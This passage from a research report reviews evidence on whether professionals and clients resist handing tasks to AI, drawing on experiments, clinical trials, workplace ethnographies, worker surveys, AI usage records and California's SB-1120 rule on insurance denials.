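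In another study, 403 people rated how willing they would be to borrow a baking machine. Participants asked to think of themselves as serious amateur bakers gave a bread-making machine an average of 0.12, compared with 1.52 for the others. For a machine that only kneaded dough, a task the researchers presented as a chore, the averages were close, at 1.08 and 1.25. The identity explanation predicts the same pattern for tax advisers, who would give up the forms but keep choosing the tax position.

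The studies give weaker evidence on why this happens. In the fishing study, Leung and colleagues say that wanting credit for the catch explained the effect, but the confidence interval in their summary runs from −0.42 to 0.12. Because that range includes zero, the study doesn't establish that explanation.

Leung and colleagues measured how strongly people identified as drivers and, two to six months later, asked 150 of them what kind of car they owned. Strong identifiers were more likely to own a manual, even after allowing for driving expertise and beliefs about which gearbox performs better. But the owners had bought their cars before the researchers measured identity, so driving a manual could have made them identify more strongly as drivers.

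Some resistance that looks like a defence of identity may instead come from a belief that doing things yourself is worthwhile. A research brief from Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people who valued manual labour resisted products that would fully replace their work but didn't mind products that made it easier. They resisted full replacement even for mowing the lawn, a task with little connection to their identity.

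### How far consumers can stand in for professionals

The medical experiments are direct evidence of what clients want, because they ask potential patients about their own care. Amateur anglers are a poorer guide to professionals. Someone who fishes for pleasure wants the experience and loses nothing important with a smaller catch, but a commercial fisherman who refused the better rod would lose money to one who accepted it.

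Amateurs also have no manager who can overrule them, whereas an employee who identifies strongly with a task may have to give it up anyway, as the floor traders did. The laboratory effects therefore probably reflect how self-employed professionals would behave better than how hospitals or banks would. In the survey of Microsoft developers, identification with a task predicted even stated preferences only modestly, which is consistent with this caution.

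A lack of expertise can also keep people from benefiting from machine judgment. In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026, about 1,300 British adults used chatbots to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group, partly because they left out symptoms that a doctor would have mentioned.

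### Doctors with the machine's answer in front of them

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimated probabilities for each disease and sometimes with the patient's history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, but seeing the patient's history did. Confident AI predictions improved the diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse.

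Combining two opinions correctly is harder than it looks. Suppose pneumonia starts at even odds, the radiologist's reading alone would raise them to 1.5 to 1 (60%), and the AI's alone to 4 to 1 (80%). If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply them:

1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1, or about 86%

The radiologist's reading and the AI's come from the same film, so if both reflect the same shadow, multiplying them counts it twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists ignored this overlap and gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. Given these errors, they concluded that hospitals would usually do better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have the radiologist work with the AI's help.

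Later trials with language models found a similar gap. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either GPT-4 or their usual reference sources on a set of difficult cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. In the group's 2025 trial of treatment decisions, however, which involved 92 doctors, those using the model scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it.

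Doctors can also follow a machine too readily. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained doctors advice from ChatGPT, with deliberate errors added for some of them. The doctors who received the errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. Doctors who ignore good advice or accept bad advice are failing to tell the two apart, and training in AI hadn't prevented this.

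Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The models in these trials are now several generations old. If the pattern holds for current models, keeping a professional in charge will reduce accuracy in more tasks as AI overtakes people, and the loss will be measurable in many defended functions.

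This pattern can change. A 2025 study by Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, and OpenAI covered 39,849 patient visits. Software read the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At first they left more than a third of its most serious warnings unresolved, but that fell to about a fifth after Penda assigned colleagues to coach them and tracked how they used it. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the clinicians and the software were the same before and after, which suggests that the coaching and tracking changed the clinicians' behaviour.

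### Liability, colleagues, pay and regulators

Participants playing admissions officers in Dietvorst's experiment lost 40 cents by trusting their own judgment over an algorithm's. A radiologist can lose a lawsuit by dismissing a correct software warning or by following a wrong one. It isn't clear which of these radiologists fear more, so doctors may resist software more or less than the laboratory results suggest.

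Participants also choose alone, in a single session, and none could lose a job to the model. An anaesthesiologist deciding whether to welcome Sedasys had to consider colleagues and the possible loss of fees. Researchers could add some of these pressures to an experiment, for example by telling radiologists that the hospital will cut its staff if they accept the software's reports, but few radiologists would believe a threat made in a study.

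Regulators and employers can also make an individual professional's preference irrelevant. In the MASAI trial, the designers, rather than individual radiologists, set the rule for which mammograms would get a second reader.

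## Workplace studies of professional identity

Members of a profession can take decades to change their minds about what their work is, and laboratory experiments, which usually last about an hour, are too short to capture this. To follow such changes, researchers have read what members wrote about a new technology over many years, or have done ethnography, spending months watching and interviewing people at work.

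### How librarians came round to internet search

Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin studied American librarians, who had long prided themselves on finding answers for the public. They analysed 199 articles about the internet from librarians' own journals over 22 years. According to the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013), the librarians' attitude changed in four steps.

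At first, librarians dismissed search engines as a product that would stay niche. More than 70 search engines appeared between 1989 and 2011, and librarians came to accept them for simple questions while insisting that people still needed help interpreting the results. Next they offered their expertise to the search companies, which proceeded without them. Finally they worked on search tools for scholarship and for their own collections. By then they had stopped describing a librarian as the person who knows the best answer and called themselves interpreters and connectors who point people to useful material.

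The librarians had technical skill, and many had built searchable databases much like what the search companies were attempting. Nelson and Irwin call this the "paradox of expertise" in their article *Defining What We Do*. People who knew what a good search looked like probably noticed the early engines' flaws quickly but took longer to see how fast the engines would improve.

The mechanism starts when a machine threatens a profession by doing something its members have used to explain why people need them. They can dismiss the machine without much consequence while few customers use it. Once many do, members can either keep claiming a task that people no longer bring to them or redefine their job around something the machine does badly. They may later have to defend the new definition against a better machine. Librarians faced this choice because anyone could type a question at home without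 asking them, just as investors could trade German bonds in Frankfurt without using the London pit.

If asked in the early 1990s which task was essential to them, librarians would probably have said answering questions. Twenty years later, they would have said helping people interpret what they find. Anyone who used only the later answer would conclude that librarians had never given up anything essential, which is how identity explanations become circular.

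Nelson and Irwin partly avoided this problem by using dated articles, which nobody could revise in hindsight. But people who write for professional journals may not be typical librarians, and those who left the profession in the 1990s had little reason to write for these journals.

### Loan consultants who lost the decision

Unlike librarians, who could ignore search engines for years, loan consultants at a large German bank had to use their new software. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 64 people during 2019: 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the software. An earlier version had recommended decisions that consultants could change or ignore. In 2017 the bank moved the decision from level 2 to level 4 by introducing a system that the researchers call CleverLoan. It approved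 or refused loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms, and consultants could not overrule it.

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant has known him for years, and under the old system she would have approved the loan despite his occasional overdrafts and a debt to another bank. CleverLoan rejects his application within minutes because he owes too much, and she has to tell him. The bank had blamed its high default rate on such personal judgment, and defaults fell after it introduced CleverLoan.

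Experienced consultants remembered being "creative artists" who made customers' dreams come true. One compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor. Most now felt like data entry assistants. They responded by focusing more on work the system had left them, such as selling savings plans and helping customers combine their debts. They also stressed that they could handle complicated questions that less experienced colleagues could not.

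Some consultants cheated by altering applicants' data. One explained that CleverLoan rejected people who had lived in Germany for only a year, so changing one year to two could turn a refusal into an approval. The supplier could see when someone altered an entry after a rejection, but it usually ignored a single consultant doing this and contacted the branch's managers only when it found a cluster. A few consultants could therefore still override the system unofficially, and a forecaster who relied on the bank's rules would slightly overestimate how much the bank had delegated.

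The bank did not plan to lay off consultants, and German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing people or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. The consultants were therefore somewhat like the financial advisers with guaranteed contracts in the experiment proposed earlier. Their unhappiness suggests that people mind losing a central task even when their pay is fairly safe, although the consultants may also have worried about promotion or their value to other employers. Identity helps to explain how the consultants felt and why some of them cheated, but the bank's managers decided who would make the loans, and they went ahead despite the consultants' unhappiness.

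The bank also moved receptionists and service-desk staff into the consultant's job, which they could now do after a short training course. These newcomers had the same title and tasks as the experienced consultants but were mostly pleased. They saw the job as accompanying the customer through the process. One was glad that a rejection left nothing to argue about, because "the decision is final".

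A profession's account of itself can therefore change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose all 100 consultants at a bank say that deciding on loans is the core of the job. Three years after the software arrives, 40 have left and been replaced by newcomers, none of whom agree (invented figures). A new survey would find that the share calling the decision essential had fallen from 100% to 60%, although all 60 who stayed still thought so. To tell whether people had changed their minds or been replaced, researchers would have to ask the same people twice. Strich and colleagues interviewed people at only one point in time, and the experienced consultants were describing a job they had lost two years earlier, which they may have remembered as better than it was.

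The consultants' new claim may not last either. CleverLoan already suggests which other products to offer each customer and supplies a script for the conversation. Librarians face a similar problem now that machines can summarise what a search finds. A forecaster can treat a profession's new claim as a clue to what it will defend next, but should check how well machines already do that work.

### Judges and radiologists who ignored the machine

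Angèle Christin of Stanford found that legal professionals with access to risk scores often dismissed them and showed little sign of redefining their professional identity. From 2015 she studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defence lawyers and probation officers, among others. From 2011 to 2015 she had observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York, where managers installed software that counted the readers of each article. *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores, just as some journalists avoided the reader counts on principle. One former prosecutor said, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors."

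Christin's article *Algorithms in practice* finds foot-dragging, gaming the system and open criticism in both settings. In later work on police and legal professionals, Brayne and Christin attribute much of the resentment to fear of losing skills and of closer monitoring by managers. They also argue that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, as happened when loan consultants edited a customer's record. The judges kept their authority to decide, so they did not have to describe their profession differently.

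A judge who ignores a tool does not necessarily feel threatened by it. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's courts and related agencies, 15 of them judges, about a sentencing tool that the state had introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless" and "boring". Pruss argues that neither distrust nor fear of automation explains this, because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised the tool.

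After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission removed the most controversial parts of the tool. An early version showed judges a detailed picture of the defendant's risk, but the final one had only a small box containing either "Additional Information", which suggested the judge might order a background report, or "NA". Counties already had their own habits about ordering these reports, and many judges had learned little about the tool. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 17% of them, who probably knew more than most about such tools. Judges may also be reluctant to admit to an interviewer that software worries them, but this box could hardly have threatened their professional identity.

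In other professions, practical obstacles may be as important as resistance. *First impressions matter* suggests that the lack of statistical reporting in fingerprint analysis may be due as much to missing software support and training as to examiners' resistance.

Comparing people in the same profession can help separate these causes. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months from January 2019 and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the AI's, which usually differed from theirs and came without reasons.

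Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly changed their minds because of the AI. When it marked a spot they had not noticed, they scrolled through the surrounding slices of the CT scan, adjusted the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. In one case, a doctor accepted two of three unexpected marks and rejected the third. Breast radiologists, who each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, mostly dismissed the marks.

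The third group estimated children's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, to help other doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. They rarely used the AI's answers, although they had been enthusiastic about it beforehand and one said the task was not "very sophisticated". The identity explanation would predict that they would hand the task over gladly. Their reference book showed one standard hand for each year of age, while the software gave answers such as "6 years 4 months". They could check such an answer only by looking again at the same X-ray and book.

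Attitudes towards AI were similarly positive in all three departments, so differences in professional identity probably do not explain why use differed. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it depended on time pressure, the richness of the images and whether the AI reduced doctors' uncertainty, which fits the explanation based on the effort of checking. The bone-age software could also have produced a map of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Installing it would be an easy test, because if the doctors then began to use the AI, opacity would explain their earlier behaviour better than pride. The researchers did not have the patients' long-term results, so they could not tell whether ignoring the AI harmed patients.

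Lebovitz and colleagues argue that accepting or ignoring a machine's answer without examining it is close to automation. That seems right for a doctor who accepts every answer, like the underwriter who confirms every loan, but a doctor who ignores every answer has not delegated anything to the machine.

### Software engineers and a moving boundary

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software themselves, came into wide use in 2025, so researchers can now watch engineers adapt to them. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers watched 13 experienced developers work for 45 minutes each, then interviewed each for 30. The developers kept control of the agent and did not "vibe", meaning accept code without examining it closely. The researchers recruited 12 of the 13 through their own contacts, and a single session can't show whether the developers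 would describe their role the same way a year later.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the AI model Claude, studied its own staff in August 2025. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August. The company sells Claude Code, the answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Anthropic's engineers may also be more comfortable with AI than most. Still, some staff were frank about their doubts, including one who said it felt like coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job".

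Most respondents in Anthropic's study used Claude often, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and one said they were less likely to use Claude for a task the more exciting it was. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or knowing the organisation. Many called this boundary a "moving target".

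The usage records suggest that the boundary did move. Design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February to 9.9% in August, while building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These are shares of use, so they don't show how much design work people still did without Claude. An engineer can also ask Claude for a plan and then choose a different one. But within six months engineers had started using Claude in the kind of work that many said they kept for themselves. The models they used were well behind those available at the end of 2026.

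Engineers at Anthropic disagreed about what they had lost. One who had been programming for 25 years called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of job satisfaction. Another had expected to feel scared or bored but found that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code." The second engineer redefined the job much as librarians did, but in months instead of decades. In 2023, both might have named the same task as the one that made them engineers, but that answer would have predicted only one of their reactions.

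Others described themselves as managers of AI agents, and one expected to become accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". They would then base their professional claim on responsibility, but that claim will be hard to sustain if they lose the skill to supervise. Some engineers occasionally worked without Claude to keep in practice.

Evidence of how developers and software testers saw themselves before generative AI may have to come from older studies, as *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) proposes, partly because teams that have not adopted it are now hard to find. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses 2025 blog posts by leading early adopters to describe how they divided work with an agent, then surveys a wider group of developers in 2026 to see how far that division still applies. Because the bloggers were successful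 enthusiasts, a difference between the posts and the survey could reflect who took part as well as a change over time. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) includes both junior and senior engineers, which matters because some juniors, like the bank's newcomers, may have no earlier version of the job to miss.

### How often professions redefine themselves

Anne-Sophie Mayer, one of the researchers who studied the loan consultants, says in LMU Munich's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* that AI in radiology, lending and recruiting has mostly changed professionals' roles and identities instead of replacing people. Her research with Strich has since grown to three organisations, which *Who am I in the age of AI* (Mayer and Strich, 2024) compares.

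Workplace studies are good at showing how people adapt, but they can't show how often people succeed, because researchers who want to interview professionals about AI have to go where professionals still work. Librarians kept their profession and have written about their new role, but few researchers interviewed elevator operators or lamplighters about how they saw themselves as their jobs disappeared. A forecaster who counted only the published cases would overestimate the chance that a profession finds a new role.

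A fairer count would start with a list of occupations that faced a machine able to do part of their work in, say, 1990, chosen without regard to what happened next. Researchers could then record how many shrank, how many kept the threatened task and how many found a new one. Trade journals from the time would supply the members' own descriptions of their work, as they did for librarians.

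## Surveys, interviews and usage records of what people delegate

Researchers who spend months in a bank or a radiology department learn a lot about a few workplaces, but they can't tell whether the reactions they see are common. Surveys can cover hundreds of occupations, though most record what people say they want. AI companies have records of what their customers do with AI, and these don't always match what people say.

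### What workers would hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes WORKBank, a database of 844 tasks from O\*NET that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs. Each worker first talked about their job in a short recorded interview, then considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Because workers were asked to assume that the AI was capable, their answers should mostly reflect what they want.

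For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. On this scale 3 means "moderately", so workers who give a task an average of 2.8 would still let AI do a fair amount of it, and the other 54% are not all tasks that workers want to keep. About 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less, and about 7% averaged 4 or more.

The ratings of individual tasks are also imprecise, because on average no more than about eight workers rated each one. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 1.2 points (an invented figure), the average of eight answers is uncertain by about 1.2 ÷ √8, or 0.4 points. A task that averaged 2.8 could easily have averaged above 3 with eight different workers.

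Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed and of tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs, but both relationships were weak (correlations of −0.28 and −0.22, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and their average rating of how much they wanted automation was above 3 for only 17.1% of their tasks.

Among answers of 3 or higher, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69%). That may partly reflect which reasons the survey listed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on open-ended interviews with 80,508 Claude users. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped being more productive would bring them, they talked about their families or free time. Only 18.8% mainly wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could do better work.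 People who mainly want more free time may care less about which tasks they keep.

### How much human involvement a task needs

Shao and colleagues also asked about a second scale, the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 to H5. The examples below are invented and show a credit analyst judging how risky a borrower is.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI does the task alone | Software reads the accounts and rates the risk |
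| H2 | AI needs a little human input | The analyst supplies a missing document |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better than either alone | Software analyses the figures, and the analyst visits the business |
| H4 | AI needs human input to succeed | Software cannot rate the risk until the analyst has assessed the managers |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | The analyst directs every step |

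H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate the tasks, with at least two experts rating each task. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining quarter.

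Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, but they interpret the answers as how much involvement workers want. A worker who hates a task but expects AI to make mistakes in it could honestly answer H4. Part of the gap between workers and experts is therefore probably a disagreement about what AI can do, and that part should shrink as workers see better systems.

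The Human Agency Scale also measures involvement, which is different from authority. The loan consultants at the German bank stayed busy entering customers' data after they lost the power to decide. An underwriter who signs an approval in a minute is barely involved but makes the final decision. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a task's place on the scale whether the machine will recommend, decide subject to a veto, or decide alone.

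### Tasks that AI can do and workers want to keep

Shao and colleagues sort tasks into four zones, based on whether workers want AI to do them and how experts rate AI's ability to do them. In the "Green Light" zone, workers want AI to do the tasks and it can. In the "R&D Opportunity" zone, workers want AI to do the tasks but it can't yet. In the "Red Light" zone, AI can do the tasks but workers would rather keep them. In the "Low Priority" zone, AI can't do the tasks and workers don't want it to.

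The Red Light zone is the closest thing to a list of where defended functions might appear, though workers' wishes alone don't keep a task with people. Those wishes correlated only weakly (0.17) with what experts thought AI could do, so a forecaster can't infer one from the other.

The Red Light zone has probably grown since the experts gave their ratings in early 2025. They judged then that AI could not do most of a mathematician's tasks without continuous human involvement, a view that now looks outdated. When AI learns to do a task that workers want to keep, the task moves from Low Priority to Red Light even if workers' preferences stay the same.

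AI may also be reaching the more enjoyable tasks first. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, 202 workers rated 171 tasks they knew well, and the researchers used patents to estimate each task's exposure to AI. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and meeting people in person. Patents reflect what inventors are working on, so they are a rough guide to what AI can do.

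Companies that build AI products don't seem to avoid the tasks that workers want to keep. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks their products could do. The start-ups were spread fairly evenly over the four zones, and 41% of the matches were in the two zones where workers had little desire for automation. This isn't surprising, since software companies sell mainly to employers.

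### What people say they do with AI and what the records show

Anthropic (2025) also used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each: 1,000 from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. It concluded that people generally kept the tasks central to their professional identity and delegated routine ones. One educator, for example, always wrote lesson plans without AI.

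Anthropic gives no figure for how many people divided their work this way. Of the 1,000 people in the general group, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, and a quarter of those, or about 14% of the group, said they set limits on their use. Others may have kept tasks for themselves without describing this as a limit. The conclusion also has the same circularity problem as other identity explanations, because people described their identity and their use of AI in the same conversation.

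About 65% of the interviewees described AI's main role in their work as assistance, and 35% described it as automation. Anthropic compared this with its records of conversations with Claude, in which 47% of tasks involved assistance and 49% automation (it could not classify the rest). It suggests five possible reasons for the difference:

- The interviewees, whom it recruited through crowdwork platforms, may differ from typical Claude users.
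- People may rework Claude's output after the conversation ends, which the records would miss.
- They may use other companies' AI products for other tasks.
- They may describe their habits inaccurately.
- They may experience their use of AI as more collaborative than it is.

The difference matters to a forecaster only if people misdescribe what they do. If someone edits Claude's draft in a word processor, they are collaborating, although the usage record looks like automation. Someone who sends the draft to a client unread has delegated the task, whatever they tell an interviewer.

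Some of the gap could also arise because surveys count people and usage records count tasks. In an invented example, 65 people use AI only for assistance and have 10 conversations a week each, while 35 use it only for automation and have 20 each. That makes 650 conversations of assistance and 700 of automation, so the records would show 48% assistance and a survey would show 65%, even if everyone described their own use correctly.

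Timing explains a little more of the gap. The 47% came from an earlier analysis, and the share of assistance on Claude.ai then rose. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports a share of 52% in November 2025, the month before Anthropic published the interviews, and 53% in February 2026. Against the November figure, the gap is 13 points instead of 18.

People have reasons to understate how much they rely on AI. In the general group, 69% mentioned the stigma of using it at work, and one fact-checker kept quiet about using it when a colleague said they hated AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether such concerns change behaviour by hiring 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback could earn them a longer contract. Workers followed the recommendations less often and did worse work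 when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them. So a professional may use less AI where colleagues can see it and more where they can't, and survey answers could reflect either level of use.

People can also delegate more than they intend to. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

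### Objections that better machines would not remove

Of the WORKBank participants, 28% expressed worry or other negative feelings when describing how they might use AI. Among these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. Doubts about accuracy should fade if AI keeps improving, but an objection to machines in a human role might not.

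Simon Friis and James Riley examined this distinction in *Performance or Principle* (2025), the survey of 940 occupations in which support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, people who object because of performance think AI is too inaccurate, unreliable, slow or expensive, and they change their minds when it improves. People who object on principle think it is wrong to use AI in a role however well it works.

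*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the method in more detail. Each participant judged 10 occupations, and the two percentages are the shares of occupations that a majority of raters were willing to automate. To measure objections on principle, Friis and Riley asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that a job "should remain off-limits to machines", and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. They called an occupation morally repugnant to automate only if the 95% confidence interval for its average lay entirely above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations remained off limits no matter how capable the AI was.

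That leaves about 30% of occupations, which most people would not automate even with a better and cheaper AI, though their objection was not clearly one of principle. Some participants may not have believed that such an AI could exist. The 12% also depends on the size of the survey. Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so the confidence intervals were wide, and borderline occupations didn't count toward the 12%. With more raters, some of these would probably have been classed as off limits and others as clearly acceptable.

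Judging an occupation as a whole hides differences between its tasks. Clergy were among the occupations that people refused to automate on principle, but a pastor whom Anthropic interviewed wanted AI to do the administration, to leave more time to "be with the people". The two views are compatible, because few people object on principle to automating a church's accounts.

Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they would and wouldn't use generative AI for. Some objected on principle to delegating particular tasks, even in jobs that the public might be happy to see AI enter. A survey of whole occupations would miss these objections. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but thought that creating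 a whole poster with it took away the integrity of art.

### What people would miss doing themselves

Wheeler and colleagues asked people about tasks in their own lives, so the answers are more informative about what clients might delegate. Respondents rated how much of each task they wanted AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). They chose 0 in 32% of answers about mental health and 10% of answers about travel.

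People who feared that AI would make life less fulfilling wanted only slightly less automation. After allowing for other factors, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale lowered the desired amount of automation by about 0.08, so someone who was extremely worried would want about 0.3 points less than someone who wasn't worried at all. Each extra point of trust in the AI raised the desired amount by 0.47.

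Wheeler and colleagues found no link between willingness to delegate and how much a task's results affected people's "long-term well-being or identity". This is weak evidence against the identity explanation, because the question combines well-being with identity. Blood-pressure medication, for example, can greatly affect someone's well-being without being part of their identity.

Wheeler and colleagues also emphasise people's wish to stay in control, but only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly reserved approval or the final say for a person. The question asked how the AI should do the task, so many respondents may have taken their own authority for granted. Designers of AI agents shouldn't assume that people want no veto just because they didn't ask for one.

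### From wishes to what employers and clients do

The studies asked different people about different things, and their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Source | Who | About what | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 1,500 US workers | 844 tasks from their own jobs | Wishes |
| Anthropic, interviews | 1,250 professionals | Their own use of AI | People's accounts of their conduct |
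| Anthropic, usage records | Claude users | Conversations with Claude | Conduct, in one company's product |
| Friis and Riley | 2,357 US adults | 940 occupations | Wishes, mostly about other people's jobs |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 US adults who had used AI | 45 tasks in work and daily life | Wishes |

Workers would automate 46% of tasks and the public would automate 58% of occupations, but these figures measure different things. A travel agent may want to keep planning trips while most customers would happily let software do it. None of the studies surveyed employers, who make most of these decisions.

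Traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software comes closest to a record of employers' choices. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of this use was automation, compared with about 50% in its chat product. Companies mostly build software for tasks they have already decided to automate, so the figure doesn't show what share of their work they delegate. It is also an unreliable guide to the trend, because PPC Land reports that the automated share later fell sharply and attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

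The design of the product may matter as much as the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares blog posts that people wrote with Claude in a chat window and in Claude Code. The typical chat took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human instruction. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI, even when both products ran the same model. People who choose Claude Code may already have wanted to delegate more. But an employer who gives staff an agent instead of a chat window will probably get more delegation, even from staff who say they prefer to collaborate.

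Using AI can also change what people want to delegate. About 9,700 Claude users answered a survey that Anthropic linked to their usage, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Wheeler and colleagues similarly found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. Optimists may delegate more to begin with, but if delegating also makes people more willing to delegate, surveys of people who haven't tried it will overstate later resistance.

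Workers who disagree with their employer can still slow delegation. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and Workplace Intelligence, in which 29% of employees admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy. But the survey counted putting company information into unapproved AI tools as sabotage. Employees who do that are using more AI than their employer allows, so the 29% doesn't measure refusal. Some of the lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers Anthropic interviewed were also waiting for their employers to lift a ban on AI so they could automate many tasks.

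Clients have more power than employees because they can take their business elsewhere, but a majority's objection doesn't stop the minority from using AI. The public put therapists among the occupations that should stay off limits to AI, yet for about 6% of the Claude users in Anthropic's 81,000 interviews, emotional support was the main thing AI had done for them. The public's objection would have stopped them only if it had become a law or a rule that the AI company had to follow.

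People's stated wishes, like the laboratory results, probably predict delegation best when those people make the choice themselves. They are a poor guide to what a manager will buy.

Researchers could use WORKBank to test how well workers' wishes predict what employers delegate to AI. They could pair tasks that experts rated as equally feasible for AI in 2025, where workers wanted to hand over one and keep the other, and record in 2028 which one employers had delegated further. If workers' wishes made no difference, the task they wanted to hand over would be ahead in about half of the pairs. With 200 pairs, a result of 60% would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the researchers would still have to check that the tasks workers wanted to keep weren't harder to verify.

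## Laws that reserve decisions for humans

Laws and regulations are better evidence of which functions someone is defending now than survey answers are, because getting them passed takes effort. Some require a person to decide each case. Others let a machine decide as long as a named person signs off and answers for the result. Still others reserve little more than a title, so a company can sell software that discusses people's troubles but can't call it therapy.

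### Insurance denials and therapy

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, and refuse it if they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has barred software from making decisions to "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. A physician or another qualified clinician must decide, and the refusal sent to the patient's doctor must give that clinician's name and direct telephone number.

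The law has no matching ban on approvals, so an insurer can probably let software approve requests by itself (level 4) while clinicians decide on refusals with the software's advice (level 2). This is not certain, because one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can harm patients' health.

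The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Three insurers' associations opposed it unless legislators dropped the clinician's final approval, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). The committee also noted that California already let only licensed clinicians refuse care as unnecessary, so the new law mainly made clear that a program couldn't do so. The doctors who wanted the rule mostly treat patients and need insurers to pay, while the clinicians who review requests work for the insurers. The association was therefore using the rule against organisations that control doctors' work. Abbott considered such organisations a bigger threat to professions than machines.

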